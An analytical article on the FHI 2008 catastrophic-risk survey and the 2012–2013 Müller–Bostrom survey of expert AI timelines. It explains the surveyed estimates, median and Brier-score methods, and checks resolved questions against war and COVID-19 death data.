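# The 2008 and 2012–2013 Oxford expert surveys on AI, scored against later evidence

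## What were the two surveys, and how can a forecast be scored?

In 2008, and again in 2012–2013, researchers at the University of Oxford asked groups of academics and other specialists to make numerical forecasts about advanced technology. The 2008 survey covered many kinds of global catastrophe that could happen before 2100, including mass death caused by superintelligent AI. The 2012–2013 survey covered only AI. It asked when machines would match people in most professions, how soon after that they might far surpass people, and how this would turn out for humanity. The main dates in both surveys are still in the future, so judging the answers today requires a way to score forecasts before those dates arrive.

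Both surveys came from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. It brought together philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists to study the long-term prospects of civilisation. Sandberg (2024), a history by one of its researchers titled *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, describes how FHI would pick up neglected topics, show that they mattered and build a field around them, with "a form of advocacy" once important insights emerged. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. In its parting statement, it blamed "administrative headwinds" in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff contracts.

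The 2008 survey was conducted at a conference on global catastrophic risks that the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) held in Oxford from 17 to 20 July that year. FHI said the conference was meant to advance knowledge of a neglected area and raise academic interest in it. According to *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?*, Reason's dispatch from the opening, Bostrom thought it might be the first conference to cover the whole range of such risks. The organisers gave participants an informal questionnaire asking for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a five-page paper that was FHI's first research report, presents the results. The participants' median estimate for human extinction through superintelligent AI was 5%. Bostrom (2013) later cited the survey in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global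 Priority* to support his remark that people who had examined the matter typically put the total existential risk this century at 10–20%. In the footnote citing it, he warned that the respondents did not necessarily represent the wider expert community.

For the 2012–2013 survey, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller sent an online questionnaire to four groups of AI researchers and theorists. They told recipients that the results would go into *Superintelligence* (2014), which Bostrom was then writing. He had begun writing about existential risk in general in 2009, and by Sandberg's account the chapter on AI grew into this separate book. Müller and Bostrom (2016) explain in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that some people were worried about advanced AI arriving within decades while others ignored the idea or called it science fiction, and that they wanted to find out how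 opinion was distributed. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), by which they meant a machine that can match or outdo a typical human in most professions. The median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of existing by 2040.

It is fair to score the answers like any other estimates, even though Müller and Bostrom wrote that their aim was to "gauge the perception", not to obtain well-founded predictions. They used the answers to support a conclusion about what to do, arguing that if experts think superintelligence is likely within decades and quite possibly bad for humanity, that is reason enough to study its impact now.

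### What the numbers stand for

Bostrom calls a risk existential if it could bring the intelligent life that began on Earth to an early end, or could drastically and permanently ruin that life's chances of developing well. An existential catastrophe occurs when such a risk is realized. Extinction is one of his four classes of existential risk. The other three are stagnation before technological maturity, technological maturity that is irreparably flawed, and a good start that later events permanently ruin. The 2008 participants estimated the probability of extinction, while Müller and Bostrom used "existential catastrophe" to explain the worst of the five outcomes they offered. A person could consistently give existential catastrophe a higher probability than extinction, because it also includes the other three classes.

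Superintelligence also has more than one definition. In his book, Bostrom defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The 2012–2013 questionnaire defined it as machine intelligence that greatly surpasses every human in most professions. The 2008 report gives no definition.

Both headline figures are medians. The median is the answer with half of the respondents below it and half above, whereas the mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. Suppose five people name the years 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 2500. The median is 2040, but the mean is 2133, which is not close to anyone's answer. Müller and Bostrom's form allowed any year from 2012 to 5000, so extreme answers could make the mean much later but not much earlier. Respondents could also tick "never". These answers could be counted in a median, as later than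 any year, but not in a mean. Müller and Bostrom left them out of both.

Each respondent named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of HLMI, and 2040 is the median of those years. Someone who named 2040 thought there was an equal chance that HLMI would not exist by the end of that year, so the figure is not a prediction that HLMI would arrive in 2040.

Medians also combine badly, as Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) point out in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a review of methods for quantifying existential threats. For example, three respondents might estimate the chance that superintelligence arrives and the chance that it kills everyone if it does. The first says 10% and 90%, the second 50% and 10%, and the third 90% and 50%. Both medians are 50%, and multiplying them gives 25%, but the respondents' own overall risks are 9%, 5% and 45%, with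 a median of 9%. This can mislead anyone comparing the two Oxford surveys, because the 2008 participants estimated an overall risk, while the 2012–2013 respondents judged the impact of HLMI on the assumption that it would at some point exist.

### How a score works

A forecast question resolves when the facts settle its answer. The 2008 question about extinction cannot resolve as "no" until 2100, and if it resolved as "yes" before then, nobody would be left to record it. The HLMI question is ambiguous. Müller and Bostrom conceded that they perhaps should have specified what "most" meant, and whether it referred to most professions or to the professions in which most people work. Two fair-minded judges could therefore disagree, from the same evidence, about whether HLMI had arrived.

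Once questions have resolved, one can check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, over a long period it should rain on about 20% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 20% chance (*A self-governing, self-regulating system for assessing scientific predictive power*, 2022). Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, checked 85 rain forecasts this way in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), grouping them by stated probability. It rained 7% of the time when the stated chance was below 20%, and only half the time when it was 80% or more. The forecasters could tell wetter days from drier ones, but their probabilities needed adjusting.

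The same article introduced what forecasters now call the Brier score. In its common modern form it is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counting as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. (Brier's own version also adds the squared error for the event's not happening. For yes-or-no questions this doubles every figure, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* shows, so scores from different sources may sit on different scales.)

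| Forecast | Score if the event does not happen | Score if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If an event does not happen, a forecast of 0% gets a perfect score and a forecast of 10% does slightly worse, but 10% may still have been the better forecast. Let the true chance of an event be q and the forecast p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster cannot change the last term, and the squared term is zero only when p equals q. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) therefore describes the score as strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities achieve the minimum on average. For example, if a hundred independent events each have a true chance of 10%, about ten will happen. A forecaster who said 10% every time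 would average about 0.09, and one who said 0% would average about 0.10.

That gap of 0.01 can only be detected over many questions. After one question the observed frequency is either 0% or 100%, and no forecast in between can match it. Someone who gave a catastrophe a 5% chance and someone who gave it 1% both expected it not to happen, so if it doesn't happen, their scores barely differ. Even twenty independent questions would leave plenty of doubt, because if each event really has a 5% chance, there is about a 36% chance that none of them will happen. Adding respondents doesn't help, since a thousand people answering the same question are all scored against the same outcome. Extinction forecasts can only be scored if someone survives, so a forecast of 0% will always score best.

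The headline date from the 2012–2013 survey is also hard to score because, as the last row of the table shows, a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens. A respondent who named 2040 as the even-odds year will get that score in 2040 whether or not HLMI exists by then. To learn anything about that person's judgement, we also need the years they gave for a 10% and a 90% chance, and preferably their answers to many other questions.

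### Evidence before the date arrives

Three kinds of evidence can still help to assess an open forecast: parts of it that have already resolved, progress towards the event, and other people's forecasts.

The closest thing to a real score comes from the parts of a forecast whose outcomes are already known. The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked both long-run questions about human extinction and short-run ones about matters such as AI benchmarks and renewable energy. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have known outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. The Oxford surveys contain less that can be scored this way. Müller and Bostrom did ask for the year by which respondents saw a 10% chance of HLMI, which can pass long before the 50% year. If HLMI had arrived before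 the 10% year, it would have been a surprise and counted against the respondents. But a well-calibrated respondent expects that year to pass without HLMI nine times in ten, so that outcome is only weak evidence about their accuracy.

Skill at short-term forecasting also does not necessarily carry over to the long term. Beard and colleagues consider testing experts on near-term AI milestones instead, but find no obvious way to tell how success on those relates to long-term success. They add that superforecasters, people with a proven record in earlier forecasting contests, became markedly less accurate when asked to look more than twelve months ahead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the same point about AI in particular. Someone may be well calibrated on whether a system will pass 90% on a named test by a named year, but badly calibrated on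 when machines will reach human-level general intelligence, which is further off and less clearly defined.

Progress towards the event is weaker evidence for scoring a forecast, but there is far more of it. If machines take over one kind of professional work after another, an early date for HLMI becomes more plausible, while a long standstill would favour later dates. For catastrophes, the closest equivalent is a near miss. Beard and colleagues report an example from the risk analyst Gordon Woo, who imagines an asteroid of a certain size with a 0.4% chance of striking in any year. A century of records would have about a 67% chance of containing no strike, and in that case an analyst who counted only strikes would underestimate the danger. Records of asteroids that passed close by would improve the estimate.

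However, predicting a date from progress requires an assumption about how much further there is to go, and a run of quick gains can stop short of the goal. Evidence about what machines can do also bears more directly on when HLMI will come than on whether it will be a disaster. Hindsight can also mislead. Bostrom treats a probability as the credence an ideally reasonable observer would have on the evidence available at the time, so an estimate can look wrong in 2026 and still have been sensible in 2012.

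A forecast can be scored without knowing the outcome by comparing it with other people's forecasts. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of how well AI systems forecast, does this for questions still open on prediction platforms. It measures the squared distance between a system's forecast and the crowd's forecast from the day before. The justification is that crowd forecasts move towards the truth as the resolution date approaches. That is reasonable for a question that closes in a few weeks, but much less so for one that closes in 2100.

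A related method, reciprocal scoring, pays people for predicting what skilled forecasters will say. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews an experiment in which participants under this rule were more accurate than participants without any scoring, and less accurate, though not significantly, than those whose pay depended on the real outcomes. So agreement with skilled forecasters can stand in for accuracy on questions they do forecast well. Nobody has established who forecasts AI well over the long range. The 2026 review cites an analysis of 95 predictions of AI timelines in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had already failed.

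The XPT organisers borrowed the idea for their long-run questions. They asked participants to predict one another's forecasts as well as the events themselves, and hoped this would reveal who understood the opposing case (*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, 2023). Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, above all about AI, and that four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, did not materially change either group's views. Comparing an answer from 2008 or 2012 with either group's forecasts can therefore show whether it was unusual, and in which direction, but not which group is right.

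## What did the 2008 conference participants estimate?

The questionnaire at the Oxford conference in July 2008 listed eight causes of mass death. For each one, participants gave their best guess at the chance that it would kill at least a million people before 2100, at least a billion, and everyone. In a final question, they estimated the overall risk of human extinction by then. Sandberg and Bostrom published the median answer to each of the 25 questions.

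| Cause of death before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| The single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| The single biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
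| The single biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

Molecular nanotech is a hypothetical technology in which vast numbers of tiny machines would build almost any object, including weapons. For wars and nuclear terrorism, participants estimated the total killed over the whole period, so a million deaths could come from many small events. For pandemics and nanotech accidents, they estimated only the number killed in the worst single event.

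Participants could also name other risks and advise policymakers. Several added totalitarian world government, climate disasters and resource shortages. Some wanted policymakers to avoid funding emerging technologies such as AI and nanotech, while others wanted crash programmes to make sure the right people got them first.

### The AI row

AI ties with molecular nanotech weapons for the highest extinction estimate, at 5%. The estimate for AI killing a billion people is also 5%, while in every other row the chance of extinction is at most half the chance of a billion deaths. For nuclear war, the estimates are 10% for a billion deaths and 1% for extinction. These figures imply that a nuclear war that killed a billion people would have about a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, and that an AI that killed a billion would be practically certain to kill everyone. This is only rough arithmetic,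 because the median answers in different columns may come from different people.

Participants therefore seem to have thought that a very large AI disaster would kill everyone. They also allowed for smaller disasters. Their median estimate for at least a million deaths was 10%, which leaves about 5% for disasters that kill between a million and a billion people.

Some of the talks gave reasons for treating AI and nuclear war differently. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke about AI on the last morning. According to Reason's conference dispatch, *The End of Humanity*, he argued that an unfriendly superintelligence would kill off humanity without a final battle. The AI could find anyone who hid, he said, and people could not learn from the mistake because they would have only one chance to get it right.

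By contrast, the speakers on nuclear war and nuclear terrorism acknowledged that neither could cause human extinction. Participants still gave nuclear war a 1% chance of doing so, but they gave nuclear terrorism only 0.03%, which was closer to the speakers' view. One of these speakers, William Potter, found it implausible that terrorists could threaten humanity with extinction by nuclear means in the near term, according to *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (Tickell, 2008), an account of a meeting held the day after the conference. Sandberg and Bostrom do not report when participants filled in the questionnaire, so the talks may have shaped their answers, or they may have held these views already.

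### Do the figures fit together?

One way to test the figures is to see whether the separate extinction risks add up to the overall risk. Suppose the eight causes are independent. Humanity survives only if it escapes all of them, so the combined risk is

1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9997) ≈ 16%.

The participants' median estimate for the overall risk was 19%. Adding the eight figures, which assumes that no two of these disasters could both happen, still gives only 17.6%. The list also counts some deaths twice, because the row for wars includes nuclear war, which has its own row. Leaving out the nuclear war row lowers the combined figure from 16.4% to 15.6%.

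Risks missing from the list could explain the difference. If they had a combined chance of about 3% of ending humanity, the total would be 19%. Some participants had such risks in mind. Four days after the conference, Sandberg wrote in his blog post *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008) that the top existential concerns were bioweapons, nanoweapons, superintelligence and "other bangs", by which he meant extinction events that nobody has thought of yet.

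However, the medians would not have to add up even if the list were complete and every participant perfectly consistent. Suppose three people judge three risks, and each gives 15% to a different risk and nothing to the other two. The median for every risk is then 0%, but all three people put the overall risk at 15%. Suppose instead that each person gives nothing to a different risk and 10% to the other two. Each median is then 10%, so the medians add up to 30%, although nobody's own total is more than 20%. The gap of three percentage points between 16% and 19% therefore does not show that participants were confused, and an exact match would not have shown that they had thought carefully.

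The estimates can be tested more strictly where one event includes another. Extinction involves more than a billion deaths, and a billion deaths is more than a million, so a consistent person's estimates cannot rise from left to right across a row. If everyone answers consistently, the medians cannot rise either, and none do. The figures for all wars are also at least as high as those for nuclear wars, as they should be. The extinction risk is higher for nanotech weapons (5%) than for all wars together (4%), which can be consistent because people could use such weapons outside a war. The nanotech speakers warned that individuals with access to the technology could wield great destructive power.

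### What is missing from the survey

The 5% estimate for extinction through AI depends on both how likely superintelligent AI is to exist before 2100 and how likely it is to kill everyone if it does. Sandberg and Bostrom did not ask about either, or about when such AI might arrive. Someone who was sure that it would exist by 2100 and thought it had a 5% chance of killing everyone would have answered 5%. So would someone who thought it had only a 10% chance of existing by then but a 50% chance of killing everyone if it did. The second person thinks superintelligence is ten times as likely to kill everyone as the first does, but readers can't distinguish these views using the published figures.

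The report's text doesn't give the number of respondents. An appendix plots the individual answers to each question as grey dots, with a bar for the median. The plots show how widely the answers varied, but they don't show which dots belong to the same person, so readers can't check whether each person's answers were consistent with one another.

Sandberg and Bostrom left blank answers out of the medians, but acknowledged that some people may have left a question blank because they thought the chance was zero. This could change a median substantially. Suppose seven people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 8%, 10% and 20%, for a median of 5%. If four more people leave the question blank and all mean zero, the true median is 2%. Without knowing how many people skipped the AI questions, it is impossible to tell how much this affected the survey's 5% median.

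Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that readers should take the results "with a grain of salt" and named two biases that may have affected them. Unpacking bias is the tendency to judge something more likely when its possible causes are spelled out. The availability heuristic is judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and a conference on global catastrophes supplies plenty of examples. In his blog post, Sandberg wrote that just having people estimate likelihoods invites "cognitive biases, politics and mixing up probability with concern".

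Averaging many people's estimates removes some errors but not the ones they share. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, explain this with the Condorcet jury theorem. If each member of a group is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and they judge independently, adding members makes the group's verdict more reliable. People who complete a survey at a conference may influence each other, so the theorem may not apply. The workshop held the next day recommended that governments use more careful methods, including prediction markets and the Delphi method. In the Delphi method, experts answer in several rounds and can revise their estimates after seeing an anonymous summary of the others' answers and reasons.

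Despite these weaknesses, the Global Challenges Report used the survey as its only source for the probability of unknown risks, as Rowe and Beard note. But the questionnaire had no row for unknown risks. The nearest thing to an estimate of them is the gap between 16% and 19%, which could easily be an artefact of using medians.

### Wars and pandemics since 2008

Most of the 25 questions are still open, but wars and a pandemic have each killed more than a million people since the conference.

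The standard source for deaths in war is the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden. It recorded around 244,600 deaths from organised violence in 2025, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026). Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2025) put the toll for 2024 at nearly 160,000, slightly lower than in 2023. Uppsala University's *Number of deaths in armed conflicts has doubled* (2023) reported at least 237,000 deaths in 2022, 97% more than the year before, which implies about 120,000 in 2021. The total for 2021 to 2025 is roughly 920,000. Uppsala University's *Major increase in conflict-related deaths* (2022) reported that the 2021 toll was approaching the record level of 2014, so including 2014 takes the total past a million. That total omits eleven full years since the conference. Some of these figures have also risen since publication. The Peace Research Institute Oslo, which uses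 the same data, now gives 188,000 for 2024.

Organised violence is a broader category than war. The 2025 total includes around 76,500 deaths in one-sided attacks on civilians and 14,500 in fighting between non-state groups such as drug cartels. But UCDP leaves out deaths from disease and starvation caused by conflicts, which can make the toll much larger, as Our World in Data's *Deaths in armed conflicts based on where they occurred, 1989-2025* (2026) points out. It is hard to argue that wars have killed fewer than a million people since 2008.

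The participants' 98% therefore has a Brier score of 0.0004, which is almost perfect. But the question was easy. Wars only had to kill about 11,000 people a year on average to reach a million deaths by 2100, and organised violence killed more than twenty times that number in 2025 alone.

The pandemic questions are harder to score. The World Health Organization's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) counts 7.0 million reported deaths from COVID-19 between 2020 and 2023. It also estimates 22.1 million excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier trends, including people who died because the pandemic disrupted their health care. Both figures are well above a million, but whether COVID-19 resolves the question about a natural pandemic (60%) or an engineered one (30%) depends on where the virus came from.

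An expert group that studied the origin of SARS-CoV-2 for more than three years found that the weight of the available evidence suggested the virus had passed to humans from animals, either directly from bats or through another species (WHO, 2025). The group could not rule out a laboratory leak, partly because China had not shared information it had asked for. A leak would not by itself make this an engineered pandemic, since a laboratory can accidentally release a natural virus. *Animal Source Most Likely Origin of SARS-CoV2* (Fletcher and Anderson, 2025) reports that the group treated deliberate manipulation as a separate hypothesis, which its chair called "largely unsupported" by other scientific and intelligence reports.

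If the virus was natural, the 60% forecast for a natural pandemic scores 0.16, better than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would score, and the engineered question remains open until 2100. If the virus was engineered, the 30% forecast for an engineered pandemic scores 0.49, and the natural question remains open. The dispute over origin matters less if we ask only whether any pandemic would kill a million people. If we assume the two kinds are independent, the medians imply a 72% chance of that, which scores about 0.08.

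The 60% estimate was probably too low, although one pandemic is weak evidence. A 60% chance over 92 years corresponds to roughly one such pandemic a century. At that constant rate, the chance of one in the first thirteen years was only about 12%.

At the conference, Gary Ackerman, a terrorism researcher, cited an expert's estimate of a 50% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years. None happened, which is only weak evidence against a 50% forecast. The participants' own 15% estimate was for at least a million deaths from nuclear terrorism over a much longer period.

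These results are of very little use for judging the estimates in the AI row. Anyone can estimate from history how often wars and pandemics kill a million people, but there is no such history for superintelligent AI. The resolved questions also concern only the lowest of the three death tolls, so they do not test whether participants could judge the chance of a billion deaths or of extinction. Even the AI estimate for the lowest toll, a 10% chance of at least a million deaths, cannot be scored yet.

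## What did the 2012–2013 survey ask, and what were the answers?

In 2012, Müller and Bostrom asked when superintelligent AI might exist and how dangerous it would be, neither of which the 2008 questionnaire had covered. To get as many replies as possible, they kept the form to one web page, with four questions about the future of AI and three about the respondent. They invited four groups to fill it in and sent up to two reminders.

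| Group | Members | When asked | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | Participants in the 2011 conference "Philosophy and Theory of AI" in Thessaloniki | November 2012 | 43 of 88 (49%) |
| AGI | Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford, December 2012 | About ten days after the conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) |
| EETN | Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | April 2013 | 26 of about 250 (10%) |
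| TOP100 | The 100 most-cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft Academic Search | May 2013 | 29 of 100 (29%) |
| All | | | 170 of 549 (31%) |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The AGI participants wanted the field to return to that goal, and most of them did technical work. The PT-AI participants leaned towards theory and often doubted claims that progress would be easy. EETN admits only researchers who have published on AI. The TOP100 authors worked mostly on technical AI and were older than the average academic. Many came from the US.

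People who belonged to more than one group received the form once, but Müller and Bostrom counted their answers in each group, so the 170 responses may have come from fewer than 170 people. The AGI group supplied 42% of the responses, which pulls the overall figures towards its views.

### What counts as high-level machine intelligence

The form began by defining HLMI as a machine able to do "most human professions" no worse than "a typical human" does them. Müller and Bostrom based the definition on behaviour because it is unclear what intelligence is, or whether a single scale can measure it. They avoided "human-level intelligence" because they thought it was vague and put some people off. They also wanted a new term because "singularity" or "artificial general intelligence" would have linked the questionnaire to particular groups or opinions. They listed "artificial intelligence" as a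 term to avoid as well, but the form was titled "Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence".

Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, had already used the abbreviation HLMI, for "human-level machine intelligence", in an informal poll of 35 people at an earlier FHI conference. There it meant a machine that could substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The 2012–2013 survey's definition is easier to meet in one respect, because it requires only "most" professions, but many professions involve physical work, which may make it harder to meet.

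Müller and Bostrom later acknowledged that "most" was ambiguous, and the ambiguity could make a large difference. Suppose there are 100 professions, and the 40 biggest employ 80% of all workers. A machine that can do only the other 60 can do most professions, but not the work of most people.

Respondents noticed other gaps in the definition, and their remarks are collected in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*. One anonymous respondent asked whether a system built for a single profession would qualify, or whether one system had to be able to learn many. If specialised systems qualified, the respondent was not sure the target was still in the future, since that would depend on whether "scientist", for example, was counted as one profession or hundreds. Another suggested that a machine combining several narrow techniques, such as one for medical diagnosis and another for legal work, might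 meet the definition without being generally intelligent.

J. Mark Bishop wrote that the wording forced him to answer "never", because he could imagine machines reaching this standard in separate, tightly specified fields but not in most professions at once. Caspar Bowden asked whether HLMI would need a body. He wrote that a program could be a run-of-the-mill accountant, doctor or lawyer, but not a tennis player. Respondents who named the same year may therefore have had different machines in mind.

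AI Impacts, a research group, later asked AI researchers a similar question in its own surveys. Those surveys also use the term HLMI but define it more strictly, so their dates and the dates from this survey refer to different events.

### When HLMI would exist

Müller and Bostrom first asked about research approaches, partly to make respondents think about what HLMI would involve before estimating when it would arrive. They then asked by what year respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of HLMI existing.

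Respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". This rules out delays caused by a world war, for example. Someone who sees a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040 on this assumption, but a 10% chance of a disruption that would prevent it, has an overall probability of 45% for 2040. The survey's dates are therefore probably a little earlier than respondents would have given without the assumption.

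| Group | 10% chance (median) | 50% chance (median) | 90% chance (median) | 50% chance (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 2092 |
| AGI | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 2073 |
| EETN | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 2097 |
| TOP100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 2072 |
| All | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 2081 |

The 10% figure means that the median respondent saw a 10% chance of HLMI by 2022, not that 10% of respondents expected HLMI by then.

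The groups' median 10% dates are within four years of one another, but their median 90% dates differ by up to 28 years. EETN has both the earliest 10% date and the latest 90% date, which suggests that its members were the least certain. The TOP100 group has the latest 10% date, but its 90% date is only five years after the AGI group's. Based on the TOP100 group's 29 replies, the most-cited researchers in the field were not much more sceptical than people who attended conferences devoted to AGI.

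The overall median of 2040 for a 50% chance is the same as the AGI group's, while the other three groups' medians are 2048 or 2050. The average of the four group medians is 2047. Müller and Bostrom allow for this in their abstract, where they give the date as "around 2040-2050". But in their conclusion they write that AI systems will probably reach "overall human ability" by then, which goes further than the survey question, which was about most professions and a typical human.

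Some summaries give the wrong dates for the TOP100. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* lists them as 2022, 2040 and 2075, which are the figures for all respondents. This puts the most-cited researchers' even-odds date ten years too early. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a post written for an online discussion of Bostrom's book, has the same error.

#### Late answers and "never"

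The mean date for a 50% chance is 2081, which is 41 years later than the median. The form allowed years up to 5000, and a few very late answers pull the mean up. If 163 people gave a year, changing a single answer from 2040 to 5000 would move the mean by 18 years and barely affect the median. For a 90% chance the gap is wider, with a mean of 2183 and a median of 2075.

Two respondents (1.2%) ticked "never" for a 10% chance of HLMI, seven (4.1%) for a 50% chance and 28 (16.5%) for a 90% chance. Ticking "never" for a 90% chance means that the respondent thought the probability of HLMI would never reach 90%, not that HLMI was impossible.

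The medians and means that Müller and Bostrom published leave out the "never" answers. This matters little at the 50% mark, where only seven of 170 answers are missing. At the 90% mark, at most 142 people gave a year. If "never" counts as later than any year, the median of all 170 answers falls about 60% of the way through those 142 in date order, instead of halfway. The median 90% date for all respondents is therefore probably later than 2075.

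Bostrom thought the medians put too little probability on late dates. In a passage of his book quoted in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, he wrote that a 10% chance of HLMI not existing by 2075, or even by 2100, seemed too low. Counting the "never" answers would partly correct this.

Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. In the question on research approaches, about 30 people (17.8%) ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", yet only seven ticked "never" for a 50% chance of HLMI. So more than twenty people must have ruled out every method but either named a year for a 50% chance or left that question blank.

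#### Earlier polls

Müller and Bostrom worded their questions to make the answers comparable with earlier polls. They obtained unpublished results from AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College marking fifty years since the meeting where the field began. The organisers had asked participants when machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said in more than 50 years and 41% said never.

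The small number of "never" answers in 2012–2013 could reflect a change of opinion, but the groups surveyed and the standard were also different. A machine could do the work of most professions while lacking many aspects of human intelligence.

The 2011 Oxford poll is a closer match, because its respondents also gave 10%, 50% and 90% years and assumed that no global catastrophe would halt progress. The medians were 2028, 2050 and 2150, all later than the 2012–2013 figures, with the 90% date later by 75 years. The stricter definition probably explains part of the gap. Because the 2011 poll had only 35 respondents, chance and the way they were selected could also explain a good deal of it.

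### From HLMI to superintelligence

The third question asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and to give the probability that superintelligence would follow within two years and within 30 years. Under the questionnaire's definitions, HLMI only has to match a typical doctor or engineer, while superintelligence has to be far better than the best one.

The median answers were a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI and a 75% chance within 30 years. Müller and Bostrom took this to mean that a rapid transition, or "fast takeoff", had a low probability and a slower one had a significant probability.

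On the two-year question, the groups' medians were 15% for AGI, 10% for PT-AI and 5% for both EETN and TOP100. The 30-year medians were much further apart, at 90% for AGI, 60% for PT-AI, 55% for EETN and 50% for TOP100. Only the AGI group's median was above the overall 30-year median of 75%. The overall mean was lower, at 62%, because some respondents gave very low probabilities.

In the abstract of a shorter 2014 version of the paper, Müller and Bostrom describe "an agreement among experts" that AI systems will move on to superintelligence in less than 30 years. The answers do not support this, because the median TOP100 author gave it a 50% chance, even assuming that HLMI already existed.

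The survey did not ask for a date for superintelligence, and adding 30 years to 2040 does not give one. A respondent who gave the overall median answers would put a 50% chance on HLMI by 2040 and a 75% chance on superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI. If that respondent thinks the time between the two does not depend on when HLMI arrives, the chance of both is 37.5%. HLMI could also arrive after 2040 and lead to superintelligence quickly, so the chance of superintelligence by 2070 would be higher, but the answers do not show by how much.

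Some respondents objected to having to assume HLMI. In a comment published by PT-AI, Tom Ziemke said he found it odd to force people who did not believe in HLMI to suppose that it would exist, and thought this would make the answers very difficult to interpret. A sceptic could either imagine a world with HLMI and answer the question as asked, or answer 0% to register disbelief, as Bishop said he felt forced to, and both kinds of answer went into the same average.

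### Good or bad for humanity

In the last question about AI, respondents again assumed that HLMI would exist at some point. Müller and Bostrom asked how positive or negative its overall impact on humanity would be in the long run. Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, and the table shows the mean probability for each. (Rounding makes two of the rows add up to 99% and 101%.)

| Group | Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) | On balance bad | More or less neutral | On balance good | Extremely good |
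|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 18% | 17% | 23% | 24% | 17% |
| AGI | 24% | 12% | 12% | 25% | 28% |
| EETN | 6% | 13% | 20% | 30% | 31% |
| TOP100 | 8% | 13% | 19% | 40% | 20% |
| All | 18% | 13% | 17% | 28% | 24% |

On average, respondents gave 52% to the two good outcomes and 31% to the two bad ones. The AGI group's mean probability for existential catastrophe was three times that of the TOP100 authors, but its mean for an extremely good outcome was also higher. The AGI group gave the two extremes a combined 52%, compared with 28% from the TOP100 authors. In the 2011 poll, which offered the same five outcomes, Sandberg and Bostrom found that many individuals gave a lot of weight to both extremes.

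Müller and Bostrom describe the split over catastrophe as one between "theoretical" groups (PT-AI and AGI) and "technical" ones (EETN and TOP100). But they also say that the vast majority of AGI participants did technical work. All the PT-AI and AGI respondents had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom helped to organise, so selection may explain the split better than the kind of work people did.

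#### HLMI or superintelligence?

The question was about the impact of HLMI, but the paper reports these answers under the heading "The impact of superintelligence". The abstract says that experts expect superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI, then that they see about a one-in-three chance of "this development" turning out badly. In his book, Bostrom labels the same results as the impact of human-level AI, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*.

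The two readings overlap because the question was about the long run, so someone who expected superintelligence soon after HLMI would have included its effects. This probably applies to most of the AGI group, but less to the TOP100 group, whose median estimate was only a 50% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI.

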